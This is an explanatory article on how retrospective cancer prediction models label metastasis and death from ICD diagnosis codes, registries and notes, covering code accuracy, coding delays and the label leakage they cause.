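# Outcome labels from diagnosis codes and death records in clinical prediction models

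## What an outcome label is and which records it comes from

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses information about a patient, such as age, blood tests and earlier diagnoses, to estimate the chance that a particular event will happen to them within a stated time. The event might be death, a serious infection or metastasis (the spread of a cancer to other parts of the body). Many of these models are retrospective, meaning that researchers build them from records that hospitals already collected during ordinary care.

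For every patient in those old records, someone has to decide whether the event happened. This yes-or-no answer is the outcome label. Researchers train the model to reproduce the labels, then measure its accuracy by comparing its predictions with the labels of other patients.

The reference standard is the best available finding of what happened to a patient. It usually comes from a disease registry or from chart review, in which trained people read the full record to establish the event and its date. Researchers who have neither often count a patient as having had the event if the record contains a certain diagnosis code or shows a death.

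### How researchers build a retrospective study

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which of its colon cancer patients will develop metastasis. Researchers first choose a cohort, the group of patients the model is meant for. For each patient they set a prediction date, which many papers call the index date. The model may use only data from before that date, and the part of the record that supplies them is the observation window. The event, here metastasis, counts if it happens during a period after the prediction date that *External validation of existing dementia prediction models on observational health data* calls the time-at-risk. Patients who have the event in that period get a positive label, and the others get a negative one.

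Some patients leave the database before the follow-up period ends. *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up* reports that many developers excluded these patients, so their models estimate a patient's risk given that the patient stays in the database.

Researchers often require a gap between the prediction date and the recorded outcome, because a warning on the day of diagnosis is of little use. The last days before a diagnosis also tend to fill the record with scans, referrals and notes that exist only because a doctor already suspects the disease. Including these in a model's inputs is called leakage, and it makes prediction look easier than it is. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* used 12 hours of intensive care data, skipped 2 hours to prevent leakage, and predicted kidney injury over the following 24 hours. Cancer models work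 over months or years. Moglia, Johnson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Artificial intelligence methods applied to longitudinal data from electronic health records* and found that gaps and prediction periods varied greatly even between models of the same cancer.

The prediction date can be a milestone that a clinician would recognise at the time, such as six months after the cancer diagnosis. Researchers can also count back from the event. One design in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* placed the prediction 12 hours before the onset of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients without sepsis had no onset to count from, so the researchers picked a random time in their stay. Rugolon, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis*, counted back from the first metastasis code in the records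 of Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. When researchers count back from the event, the date on the label also determines which data the model gets, so an error in that date shifts the observation window.

Before training, the researchers set aside part of the cohort, often a fifth, as a held-out test set. They train the model on the remaining patients and report the accuracy of its predictions for the held-out ones. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, advise making this split first and preparing each part separately, because information from test patients can otherwise leak into training. Testing on held-out patients helps detect a model that has merely memorised its training patients, but it doesn't detect systematic mistakes in the labelling rule, because the same rule labels both parts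 of the cohort. Predictions that reproduce such a mistake count as correct in the reported accuracy.

### How a diagnosis becomes a code

The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's catalogue of diseases and causes of death. WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)* lists health statistics, death certificates, payment systems and research among its uses. The tenth revision, ICD-10, took effect in 1993, and ICD-11 followed in 2022. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) counts 132 countries at various stages of moving to ICD-11, but retrospective studies use past records, which mostly carry ICD-10 or older codes. Sweden adopted ICD-10 in 1997, and the United States did so only in October 2015.

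An ICD-10 code is a letter followed by at least two digits, and further digits add detail. C18 is colon cancer. C77 is metastasis in the lymph nodes, C78 is metastasis in the respiratory and digestive organs, and C79 is metastasis at other and unspecified sites. CDC's *Classification of Diseases, Functioning, and Disability* explains that American hospitals use an expanded version, ICD-10-CM, for living patients, while American death certificates use the standard ICD codes.

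A metastasis code begins with a clinical finding. For example, a radiologist sees new spots on a patient's liver, and an oncologist reads the report and writes "liver metastases" in the notes. Someone then translates those words into the diagnosis code C78. In the United States, a professional coder usually does this after the hospital stay ends. *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software* describes how the codes then place the stay in a payment group. Elsewhere, clinicians do the coding. In the intensive care units studied in *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, the treating physician assigned one set of codes per patient and completed it at discharge. *Construction of a semi-automatic ICD-10 coding system* compares the two approaches and rates clinicians as faster and professional coders as producing better-quality coding.

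American coders work from the provider's diagnosis and do not judge whether it is correct. Under the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), issued by the federal agencies CMS and NCHS, the provider's statement that a patient has a condition "is sufficient", whatever clinical criteria the provider used. If the notes conflict, the coder asks the provider. A code is therefore evidence that a clinician wrote a diagnosis down. If no clinician wrote down a diagnosis of metastasis, the coder does not assign a metastasis code for the spots on the scan.

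Payment also affects which codes are recorded. Albu and colleagues warn that hospitals may code too little or too much, and that a code sometimes reflects a disease the doctors were only considering. They add that coders typically enter codes after discharge, without recording when the doctors made the diagnosis. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, is found to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies days later after a cardiac arrest. The final list of codes covers the whole course, although on the first day the doctors knew only about the pain. The coding delay is the time between the clinical finding of a condition and the date of its first code.

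Ludvigsson, Andersson and colleagues (2011) examined the Swedish inpatient register in *External review and validation of the Swedish national inpatient register*. Each row in the register is one hospital discharge, with an admission date, a discharge date and a list of diagnoses, but no separate date for each diagnosis.

Researchers learn about deaths from other records. A hospital's discharge data usually show whether the patient left alive; the Swedish register has a category "deceased". The death certificate lists the conditions that led to a death. CDC explains that these conditions are translated into ICD codes and that a set of rules then determines which one is the underlying cause. National collections such as Sweden's Cause of Death Register and the US National Death Index also include deaths outside hospital. When the national index is not yet up to date, researchers use information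 from relatives and obituaries, as Oelsner, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2025) did in *Classifying COVID-19 hospitalizations in epidemiology cohort studies*.

### Four patients

Four invented patients show what can happen between the finding and the label. All four are diagnosed with colon cancer in month 0. The researchers set the prediction date at month 6 and ask whether metastasis appears between months 7 and 18. They label a patient positive if a code from C77 to C79 appears in that period and negative otherwise. They take the date of the first such code as the date of metastasis.

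| Patient | What happened | Metastasis code | Code-based label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Scan shows liver metastases in month 10 | Month 10, same day | Positive, month 10 | Right |
| B | Scan shows liver metastases in month 10 | Month 13 | Positive, month 13 | Right event, wrong date |
| C | Scan shows liver metastases in month 10; dies in month 14 | None | Negative | Wrong |
| D | No metastasis; dies of a heart attack in month 14 | None | Negative | Right, by luck |

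The three-month error for B is harmless if the prediction date stays at month 6. If the researchers set the prediction date one month before the code, it falls in month 12 for B, two months after the scan. The observation window then includes the radiologist's report, and a model that uses the report is detecting a metastasis that was already known.

C and D look identical in these data. Each has a colon cancer code, a death in month 14 and no metastasis code. The rule labels both negative, which is correct only for D. A reviewer with the full chart would find C's scan report. *A software package for efficient patient trajectory analysis*, a study of bladder cancer, reports cases like C, in which patients on treatment for advanced cancer still had an early-stage code in their records.

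### The accuracy of a label and the accuracy of a model

Researchers assess a label's accuracy by comparing it with a reference standard. Oelsner and colleagues did this for a group of 14 American cohort studies, whose reviewers read the records of patients hospitalized with COVID-19. For kidney injury, the discharge code compared with the reviewers' definite findings as follows.

| | Review confirmed kidney injury | Review did not confirm it | Total |
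|---|---|---|---|
| Code present | 146 | 23 | 169 |
| Code absent | 88 | 617 | 705 |
| Total | 234 | 640 | 874 |

Label sensitivity is the share of true events that the label marks as events, here 146 of 234 (62%). Label specificity is the share of non-events that it marks as non-events, here 617 of 640 (96%). The label's positive predictive value (label PPV) is the share of patients with the code who had the injury, here 146 of 169 (86%). Its negative predictive value (label NPV) is the share of patients without the code who did not have the injury, here 617 of 705 (88%). The reviewers were looking for kidney failure caused by COVID-19, so some of the 23 patients with the code whom they counted as non-events may have had a kidney injury with another cause.

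A label's PPV depends heavily on how common the event is. The same study had only 7 definite heart attacks among 935 records. The heart attack code had a specificity of 99% but a PPV of only 33%, because there were 8 false positives and 4 true positives.

The most common measure of a model's accuracy is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive patient gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model assigns A a risk of 80%, C 70%, B 60% and D 20%. All three patients with metastasis rank above D, so the AUROC measured against the patients' true conditions is 1. Under the code-based labels, C counts as a negative. In one of the four pairs of a positive and a negative patient, the negative patient, C, now scores higher than the positive one, B, so the AUROC falls to 0.75 even though the model and its scores are the same.

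The error can also make a model look better than it is. Another model might give A 80%, B 70%, D 20% and C 10%. Its AUROC is 1 when measured against the codes, but it ranks only two of the three pairs correctly when measured against the true outcomes. Researchers who relied on the codes would therefore prefer this model even though it is the worse one.

Even switching between two correct labels can change a model's AUROC. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* kept one intensive-care model fixed and changed only the period in which a death counted. The AUROC was 0.937 for death within 48 hours and 0.897 for death within 30 days.

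Papers also report a model's sensitivity and specificity, which are easy to confuse with those of the label. A model with a sensitivity of 90% flags 90% of the patients who have a positive label. If the label picks up only 62% of true events, that 90% is calculated without the other 38%.

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so halving every predicted risk leaves it unchanged, though the risks may then be far too low. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the event happens. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the event. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* notes that calibration matters because users often read a model's output as a probability. Researchers check calibration, like AUROC, against the labels. In the four-patient example, two patients are labeled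 as having metastasis but three have it, so a model that matched the labels would understate the risk.

### Why researchers use these labels

Chart review is slow. Oelsner and colleagues needed about 30 minutes per record, with a median length of 59 pages, and their 17 reviewers took 28 months to review 1,237 events. At 30 minutes per record, a cohort of 4,000 patients would take 2,000 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Each of these records covered a single hospital stay, while a cancer patient's history can run for years. Records can also be hard to obtain. The team requested 1,768 and received 1,523.

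Diagnosis codes already exist for nearly everyone who has been in hospital. The Swedish inpatient register records about 1.5 million discharges a year, more than 99% of the national total. Ludvigsson and colleagues reviewed 132 papers and found that the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of recorded diagnoses that are correct, differed between diagnoses but was generally between 85% and 95%. A register with a high PPV can still miss cases, and the results on missed cases are more mixed. A comparison with specialist registers found that the Swedish patient register contained 96% of first strokes, 83% of prostate cancers and 76% of multiple sclerosis cases.

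Codes also make a study easier to repeat, because another team can apply the same list of codes to another hospital's data, even if coding habits there differ. Chart reviewers have to use judgement, and they sometimes disagree. In the COVID-19 study, their agreement was 0.85 or higher for most conditions but only 0.60 for heart attacks, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Albu and colleagues point out that if a hospital wants to check a model a year after introducing it, labels from chart review would require the same experts to repeat the same procedure on new patients, which is rarely feasible. If the labels came from codes, the hospital can apply the same list again.

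## Using codes C77-C79 as a stand-in for metastasis

Researchers who want to label metastasis from ICD-10 codes usually start with C77, C78 and C79. ICD-10 calls a metastasis a "secondary malignant neoplasm" and groups these tumours by the site they spread to. The table follows *Chapter II Neoplasms* in the British NHS edition of ICD-10.

| Category | Sites | Less obvious contents |
|---|---|---|
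| C77 | Lymph nodes of the head and neck, chest, abdomen, armpit, groin or pelvis | Lymph node tumours of unspecified origin |
| C78 | Lung, pleura (lining of the lung), bowel, peritoneum (lining of the abdomen), liver and other respiratory and digestive organs | Malignant fluid around the lung (C78.2) or in the abdomen (C78.6) |
| C79 | Kidney, bladder, skin, brain, bone, ovary, adrenal gland and other sites | Cancer that the doctor described only as disseminated or generalised (C79.9) |

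A C77-C79 code gives the site of the metastasis but not the cancer it came from. If a patient has had both colon and breast cancer, C78.7 (liver) does not show which of them spread. The code also does not distinguish a new metastasis from one diagnosed years earlier, because clinicians and coders enter it again at later visits.

### Deciding which codes count

An early choice is whether to include C77, the code for cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. Cancer often reaches the nodes near the original tumour before it reaches other organs, which doctors call regional spread. A colon cancer that has spread only this far is stage III, and surgeons usually treat it with the aim of a cure. Distant metastasis, which researchers usually want to predict, makes it stage IV. C77 covers both regional and distant nodes. The digit after the point gives the position of the nodes, but whether that position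 counts as regional depends on the tumour. For example, armpit nodes (C77.3) are regional for breast cancer but distant for colon cancer.

The rule in the four-patient example accepts C77, so a patient whose surgeon removed cancerous nodes along with the colon tumour in month 0 would become positive in month 8 if a clinic entered the node code again at a follow-up visit. *Association of Breast Cancer Screening Behaviors With Stage at Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, an analysis of American insurance claims, leaves out the lymph node codes because they mostly indicate regional disease. But its list runs from C78 to C80, and in the American edition C80.1 means a cancer of unspecified site and does not indicate spread.

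C80.0 means different things in American and British coding. Under the CMS and NCHS guidelines, American coders use it for advanced metastatic disease when the record specifies no sites. In the NHS edition, it means that the site of the original tumour is unknown, and disseminated cancer belongs in C79.9. A team that applies an American code list to British data needs to check this code first.

Researchers can also keep only the codes that fit the cancer they study. Vyas, Kamat and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Performance of Prostate Cancer Disease‐Specific Phenotypes Identified Using Real‐World Databases*, reviewed 29 studies of definitions for prostate cancer research and listed examples of both approaches from American veterans' hospitals. One team accepted every code for secondary tumours, including all of C77, and reached a label sensitivity of 73% and a label specificity of 86%.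 Another team accepted only the codes for bone, bladder, and the nodes of the groin and pelvis, and reached 81% and 95%. A longer list should produce more false positives, but adding codes cannot reduce the number of true cases found. The teams studied different patients and used different reference standards (radiology reports and chart review), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of C77.

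The American edition of ICD-10 has a separate category, C7B, for metastases of neuroendocrine tumours, which arise from hormone-producing cells. The NHS edition does not. Coding notes in Skyscape's *Malignant neoplasms of ill-defined, other secondary and unspecified sites (C76-C80)* exclude these metastases from C79. A similar note in AAPC's *ICD-10-CM Code for Secondary malignant neoplasm of respiratory and digestive organs C78* assigns liver metastases of carcinoid tumours, a common neuroendocrine type, to C7B.02. Leaving out C7B would remove most of the true positives in a study of neuroendocrine tumours, but it matters little in a study of ordinary colon cancer.

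Code lists also go out of date as new codes are added. ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released* reports new American codes from October 2026 for metastases in the larynx (C78.31), pharynx (C78.32) and oral cavity (C79.83). A program that accepts any code beginning with C78 or C79 will include these, but one that checks a fixed list of full codes will miss them.

Some false positives come from diagnoses that were only suspected. If doctors have not settled on a diagnosis by the end of a visit, the American guidelines allow coders to enter the symptoms instead. After a hospital stay, however, coders may record a diagnosis that is still "probable", "suspected" or "rule out" at discharge, except for HIV, which must be confirmed. A patient who leaves hospital with "probable liver metastases" can therefore have a C78.7 code even if a later biopsy shows a harmless lesion.

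Requiring a second code on a later date removes many of these cases, but how many true cases it misses depends on how often patients come back. Kroenke, Ruddy and colleagues (2025), in *Using Electronic Health Records to Classify Cancer Site and Metastasis*, studied 50,559 patients at the Mayo Clinic's oncology clinics who were in E2C2, a trial of symptom care. Patients with any metastasis code had a median of 8 such codes (range 1 to 1,004), so at least half would easily meet a two-code rule. But the rule would turn some of the most severe cases into negatives, such as patients who die a week after the first code, before a second is recorded.

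Requiring a second code does not help when the tumour is real but is not a distant metastasis. Under the American guidelines, if a patient's original tumour is gone, coders assign a secondary-tumour code to any mention of "extension, invasion, or metastasis" to another site. A colon cancer that grows back directly into the bladder wall can therefore receive the same code as one that reached the bladder through the blood.

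The opposite mistake is to record a metastasis as a new primary cancer, such as coding colon cancer that has spread to the liver as liver cancer. Nordstrom, Simeone and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of Claims Algorithms for Progression to Metastatic Cancer*, suspected this at Geisinger, an American health system, because patients whose cancer had spread often had codes for a second primary cancer. Counting those codes as metastases did not help. Among the lung cancer patients, it found no additional true cases and wrongly flagged 15 more people. The team had already excluded patients with another type of cancer on or before the date of diagnosis, a simple way to reduce doubt about which cancer spread.

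Researchers must also separate spread already present at diagnosis from later spread. The codes are the same for both, so they have to use dates. Nordstrom and colleagues excluded anyone with metastasis before or within 60 days after the cancer diagnosis, to allow for the initial tests. For breast cancer, a longer exclusion period made the codes somewhat more specific but lost some true cases. In *Defining international approaches for the detection of emergent metastasis*, Theophanous, Cheeseman and colleagues describe a rule at Oslo University Hospital that also uses staging. If doctors first recorded M0, meaning no distant metastasis, a later metastasis is definitely new. Without that record, the hospital assumes the metastasis is new, which can be wrong for patients whose cancer was diagnosed at another hospital.

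### How accurate the codes are

The largest recent test covers prostate cancer in the United States. *Validity of Diagnostic Codes to Identify Metastatic Prostate Cancer in Medicare Claims* (Zhou, Raval and colleagues, 2025) includes 72,840 men aged 66 or older who were diagnosed between 2016 and 2019. The codes came from bills sent to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and the reference standard came from SEER, a national collection of cancer registries. A man counted as positive if a metastasis code appeared within two months before or after his diagnosis.

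The label sensitivity was 68.9%, the specificity 98.0%, the PPV 78.1% and the NPV 96.8%. The codes correctly flagged about 4,600 of the 6,684 men with metastasis, missed about 2,080 and wrongly flagged about 1,290 men without it. By the codes, 8.1% of men had metastasis, close to the registry's 9.2% because the two kinds of error partly cancel, although some 3,400 individual labels were wrong. The overall accuracy was 95.3%, only 4.5 percentage points higher than the 90.8% that would result from labelling every man negative.

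Wrong labels were more common among men aged 85 or older, African American men and men from counties with a low socioeconomic index. Zhou and colleagues counted disagreement in either direction, so their result does not show whether the codes missed metastases in these men or wrongly added them.

The study tested the codes only for metastasis at diagnosis, when doctors are staging the cancer. A model that predicts later spread needs labels for metastasis that develops after diagnosis, which is harder to identify from codes. The closest test of such labels is the older Geisinger study by Nordstrom and colleagues, which used ICD-9 codes. They followed patients with stage I to III cancer, and research nurses read the charts to identify who developed distant metastasis. The codes found 14 of the 33 colorectal cancers that spread and wrongly flagged 18 other patients.

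The table compares results for codes used alone. The veterans' and New Jersey figures come from the review by Vyas and colleagues.

| Patients | Codes | Reference standard | Label sensitivity | Label specificity | Label PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, prostate cancer, at diagnosis | ICD-10 | Registry | 69% | 98% | 78% |
| Veterans, prostate cancer, selected codes | ICD-9 and ICD-10 | Chart review | 81% | 95% | 88% |
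| Veterans, prostate cancer, all secondary-tumour codes | ICD-9 and ICD-10 | Radiology reports | 73% | 86% | 78% |
| New Jersey hospital inpatients, prostate cancer | ICD-9 | Chart review | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Geisinger, breast cancer, later spread | ICD-9 | Registry and chart review | 65% | 86% | 14% |
| Geisinger, lung cancer, later spread | ICD-9 | Registry and chart review | 61% | 77% | 47% |
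| Geisinger, colorectal cancer, later spread | ICD-9 | Registry and chart review | 42% | 93% | 44% |

Earlier accuracy estimates for single metastatic sites varied just as much. In *Systematic Review of Validation Studies*, Hincapie, Saverno and colleagues (2019) searched 3,740 articles for tests of how well codes in American claims data identify liver, lung, brain and bone metastases. They found only five that qualified, all using ICD-9. For bone metastases, sensitivity ranged from 48% to 96% and specificity from 53% to 98%.

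Kroenke and colleagues compared six sources of information about the same patients: diagnosis codes, a program that searched the clinical notes, the cancer registry, treatment plans, drugs for incurable cancer, and visits to a clinic for early-stage drug trials. The codes marked 44.4% of patients as metastatic and the text program marked 44.2%, but the two methods classified 23% of the cohort differently.

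Codes and text agreed for 77% of patients, while two methods that each flagged 44% of patients at random would agree for about 51%. The observed agreement therefore covers 26 of the 49 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a kappa (chance-corrected agreement) of 0.53. Kappa does not measure accuracy, because both methods can miss the same patient, and the team did not check the codes against chart review. They concluded that such methods may be good enough to describe a cohort, but that a trial with metastasis as its main outcome may need detailed chart review.

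### Why codes miss cases and why results vary

Patients with metastasis are much more likely to get a wrong label than patients without it (31% versus 2% in the Medicare study). A patient with metastasis is labeled positive only if every step from the scan to the code succeeds at a hospital or clinic whose data the researchers hold. A false positive occurs only if someone enters a metastasis code for a patient who doesn't have metastasis.

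The code for the original cancer is often enough to explain a visit, so nobody may notice that the metastasis code is missing. Theophanous and colleagues report that Oslo's codes for original tumours are very comprehensive but that metastasis codes are missing more often. Metastasis codes can also be missing because patients are treated elsewhere. Nordstrom and colleagues found fewer metastases than expected and thought that some patients with advanced cancer had gone to specialist centres.

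False positives can still outnumber missed cases when metastasis is rare. Only 17 of the 502 breast cancer patients at Geisinger developed it. The codes missed 6 of those 17 and wrongly flagged about 68 of the other 485. Some of those 68 may have had metastases, because the insurance claims included care at outside hospitals, while the registry and charts did not cover diagnoses made there.

The accuracy of the codes differs between cancers even within one hospital. *Accuracy of Medicare Claim-based Algorithm to Detect Breast, Prostate, or Lung Cancer* (2017) compared Medicare codes for bone metastases with the medical records of patients at one teaching hospital and its clinics. Label sensitivity was 97% for breast cancer, 92% for prostate cancer and 74% for lung cancer, and the PPV was also lowest for lung cancer. Good results for one tumour type, such as prostate cancer, are therefore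 weak evidence of accuracy for another, such as colon cancer.

How providers are paid may explain part of the variation between settings. American hospitals have a financial reason to record a metastasis during a stay, which may have contributed to the near-perfect result in the New Jersey study of inpatients. *Authentication of Algorithm to Detect Metastases in Men with Prostate Cancer*, which reports that study, cautions that other hospitals, caregivers or billing departments may code less accurately. The Medicare study included only men in the traditional programme, which pays for each service, so its figures may not hold for men in Medicare's private plans.

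There is less evidence from Europe. Vyas and colleagues cite a Danish study of 212 men in which a code from C77 to C79 counted as metastasis only if the patient also had a high level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. This definition had a PPV of 16% (confidence interval 6% to 32%). Vyas and colleagues suggest that PSA is a poor guide to metastasis and can rise before metastasis develops. They list no Danish result for the codes alone, so the low PPV does not show that Danish metastasis codes are unreliable.

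### Registries, pathology and treatment records

A cancer registry is usually a better source than codes for spread at diagnosis, because trained staff record the stage from the patient's documents. It is much less useful for later spread because, as Kroenke and colleagues explain, registries typically do not update the stage as the disease progresses. The Mayo Clinic's registry also covered only 48% of their cohort and agreed poorly with the codes (kappa 0.22). Registry entries at diagnosis can be incomplete too. In *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes*, Balaji, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that metastasis status was missing or unknown for 675 of 1,260 lung cancer patients (54%) in the registry of Emory University's cancer centre.

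A pathology report of colon cancer cells in a liver biopsy is close to proof of metastasis, and it has a date. But doctors do not biopsy every suspected recurrence, so a label that requires pathology misses patients diagnosed from a scan. Theophanous and colleagues report that coded pathology data in Leeds include the location of a metastasis, while Oslo's show only that one exists.

Treatment records can identify some metastases that the codes miss. In one study of veterans in the review by Vyas and colleagues, adding drugs for metastatic prostate cancer to the codes raised label sensitivity from 73% to 80%, while the PPV fell from 79% to 75%. Rules based on drugs go out of date when doctors start using the drugs earlier in the disease, as has happened with enzalutamide and darolutamide. They also restrict the choice of model inputs, because a model that uses a prescription as a predictor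 is partly predicting its own input if the same prescription helps to define the outcome.

Treatment goals are a similarly incomplete marker of metastasis. Kroenke and colleagues counted a patient as metastatic if a treatment plan gave the goal as "Palliative" or "Control", but only 31% of the cohort had a plan with a stated goal, and patients with a different goal could still have metastasis.

### Reading the notes by computer

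Scan reports and doctors' notes contain much of what the codes leave out. Simple programs search them for words such as "metastasis" and apply rules to discard phrases such as "no evidence of metastasis". One such program, at the Mayo Clinic, found 85% of the metastatic cases in a reviewed sample of 500 patients. Theophanous and colleagues report that at Maastricht University Medical Centre, software finds the relevant passages and an oncology nurse checks them. This method gives the site and date of each metastasis but takes staff time.

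The main advantage is scale. *Automated real-world data integration improves cancer outcome prediction* (2024) describes how researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center used text processing to label 705,241 radiology reports, far more than a team could annotate by hand.

Large language models can do this work without hand-written rules for each phrase. Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues tested five models on 300 German radiology reports from University Hospital Basel (*Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, 2026). The task was to decide, for each part of the body that a scan covered, whether the report described a metastasis. Two people did the same task independently, and a senior oncologist settled their disagreements. The best model was right in 97.6% of decisions and the human readers in 98.4%.

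However, only 193 of those 2,634 decisions were positive, so answering "no" every time would have been right 92.7% of the time. The reported figures imply that the best model found about 75% of the metastases, compared with about 91% for the human readers. Its PPV was slightly higher than theirs, at 91% against 87%. Llama 3.3 had a PPV of only 65%, so the choice of model matters a lot. Errors were concentrated in findings about the lungs and lymph nodes, which radiologists often describe in ambiguous language.

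The best model took 45 seconds per report, and a person took about two minutes. All five models ran on the hospital's own computers, so no patient data left its network, but this required a server with eight high-end graphics processors. The models date from December 2024 to August 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

Balaji and colleagues gave models all the notes from within 30 days of a patient's lung cancer diagnosis. The best model had a sensitivity of 85% and a PPV of 75% against the registry in 116 test patients. The team then reread the notes in the 23 cases where the model and registry disagreed. The notes supported the model in nine cases, the relevant text was missing in six, and the wording was ambiguous in six. The model was plainly wrong in the other two. Counting the nine as correct would raise its PPV to about 90%. This correction favours the model, because the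 team did not reread the cases where both sources agreed but might have been wrong.

The Basel team found the same weakness in its human reference standard. Two senior oncologists reviewed 64 metastasis decisions on which the best model and the reference disagreed, without knowing the source of either answer, and upheld the reference in 48. Some apparent errors in any validation study, including studies of diagnosis codes, are probably errors in the reference standard.

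A model that reads individual reports accurately can also mislabel a patient, because a patient's history may contain dozens of reports and a single false positive can add a metastasis that never occurred or date a real one too early. Lambert (2025) examined this problem in *Deep Learning Models to Screen Electronic Health Records*, using smaller language models to read physicians' notes from Manitoba, Canada. The patients already had stage 4 breast or colorectal cancer, and the models looked for further progression. When the models replaced chart review entirely, three of the four better ones overestimated how many breast cancer patients had progressed by a given time.

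The estimates were closer when the models only selected notes for people to check, which removed more than 84% of the notes from the review. For colorectal cancer, this method undercounted progressions slightly because the models missed 21% to 27% of the notes that reported one, so the reviewers never saw those notes.

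## Dating the event when codes arrive late

When researchers date an event by its first diagnosis code, any coding delay makes the date in the label too late. Patient B's label correctly recorded a metastasis but dated it three months after the scan, when the first code appeared.

### Where the delay comes from

Coders usually work after discharge, so a metastasis that a scan shows on the second day of a three-week stay gets its code almost three weeks later. Albu and colleagues suggest dating codes that lack their own dates to the end of the stay. This is the cautious choice for a model's inputs, because no diagnosis then appears before the doctors made it, but it makes an outcome look later than it was. Using the admission date instead can place the metastasis before the scan that found it.

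Other delays last much longer than a hospital stay. If a hospital outside the researchers' data finds the metastasis, the data contain no code for it until the patient comes to a hospital they cover. A doctor may keep using the code for the original cancer until a new treatment requires the metastasis code. England's national hospital data cover admissions, including day cases, but are often missing diagnoses from outpatient clinics. A metastasis diagnosed at an outpatient visit may therefore have no code until the patient is admitted for treatment, and may never have one if the patient isn't treated.

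Privacy rules can make the date even less precise. The Dutch study *Artificial intelligence for early detection of lung cancer in GPs' clinical notes* had only the month in which each diagnosis code entered the database, so the researchers used the middle of that month as the date.

### How long the delays are

Phuong, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of real-world data for diagnosis of metastatic prostate cancer*, measured the delay in a random sample of 100 patients with a metastasis code (C79, or 198.5 in ICD-9) from one institution's records for 2013 to 2021. Physicians established the true date of metastasis from imaging or pathology. The median delay until the first code was 4 months, with an interquartile range of 0 to 15 months, so about a quarter of the patients waited 15 months or more for a code. Patients were still visiting the clinic during that time, as the median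 time from diagnosis to the next visit was less than a month.

The delay depended on the clinic's software and the type of scan. In June 2018 the clinic gave its doctors a separate label for metastatic prostate cancer to select at each visit. ICD codes came an average of 6.5 months sooner after this change (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 11.2), with adjustment for the type of scan. They came 5.7 months later (0.5 to 10.8) for patients whose metastasis appeared on a PSMA PET scan, a newer and more sensitive method, than for other patients. Among patients seen after the change, the median delay was 2 months for ICD codes alone and 1 month when the team also counted the clinic's own label. Delays can therefore change within one hospital over a few years, and a model's training and test data may have different delays.

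Phuong and colleagues sampled only patients with a code, so they missed anyone who never received one or had not yet received one by 2021. This makes the measured delays too short. But they did not look for C77 or C78, which might have given some patients an earlier first code and so a shorter delay. Codes can also come too early. Of the 100 patients, 5 had received C79 for cancer in regional lymph nodes and 10 for tests after a rising PSA.

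The Geisinger study by Nordstrom and colleagues provides an indirect measurement for three other cancers. In calculating label sensitivity, the team counted a metastasis as found only if its first code appeared within 90 days before or after the date in the chart. They also reported how many of the same patients had a metastasis code shortly after a scan or pathology test at any point in follow-up. The last column is derived from the reported sensitivities.

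| Cancer | Patients whose cancer spread | Any metastasis code in follow-up | First code within 90 days of the chart date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 17 | 16 (94%) | 11 (65%) |
| Lung | 61 | 53 (87%) | 37 (61%) |
| Colorectal | 33 | 28 (85%) | 14 (42%) |

The codes seemed to miss 19 of the 33 colorectal metastases, but 14 of those 19 patients did have a code, recorded at the wrong time. The study does not show how many of these codes were late and how many were early. The published sensitivities therefore understate how well the codes identify whether a cancer ever spread, but the codes are still poor for researchers who need the date.

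In a newer and much larger study, *Value of hospital administrative data linked to national cancer registry records*, Almilaji, Sharples and colleagues (2025) linked hospital and registry data for 186,236 patients diagnosed with colorectal cancer in England between 2013 and 2018. The registry recorded metastasis at diagnosis in 42,843 of them. Of these, 52% had a metastasis code in the hospital data within a month of the cancer diagnosis, another 26% had one by six months, and the remaining 22% had none by then. About half of those without a code had neither major surgery nor chemotherapy, and Almilaji and colleagues think such patients had fewer admissions in which a coder could record the metastasis.

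These figures are for metastasis at diagnosis, when patients are having many tests and hospital visits. They also do not fully separate coding delay from medical delay. The codes had a second, smaller peak 4 to 6 weeks after diagnosis, which fits the time needed to get further test results.

### How a late code turns prediction into detection

Suppose the researchers set the prediction date by counting back from the first code. The doctors found the metastasis *d* before that code, where *d* is the coding delay, and the model makes its prediction *g* before it, where *g* is the gap. If *d* is larger than *g*, the diagnosis came *d* − *g* before the prediction date. Patient B has a coding delay of three months, so with a gap of one month, the diagnosis came 3 − 1 = 2 months before the prediction date.

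Given the delays that Phuong and colleagues measured, a 30-day gap would put the prediction after the diagnosis for more than half of the patients, and a one-year gap would do so for at least a quarter.

By that time the record contains the radiologist's report and a letter from the oncologist about what to do about the metastasis. It may also show a new cancer drug or strong painkiller, a biopsy result, or an appointment with the palliative care team. A model with access to these data can give the patient a high risk score without having learned anything about who will develop metastasis.

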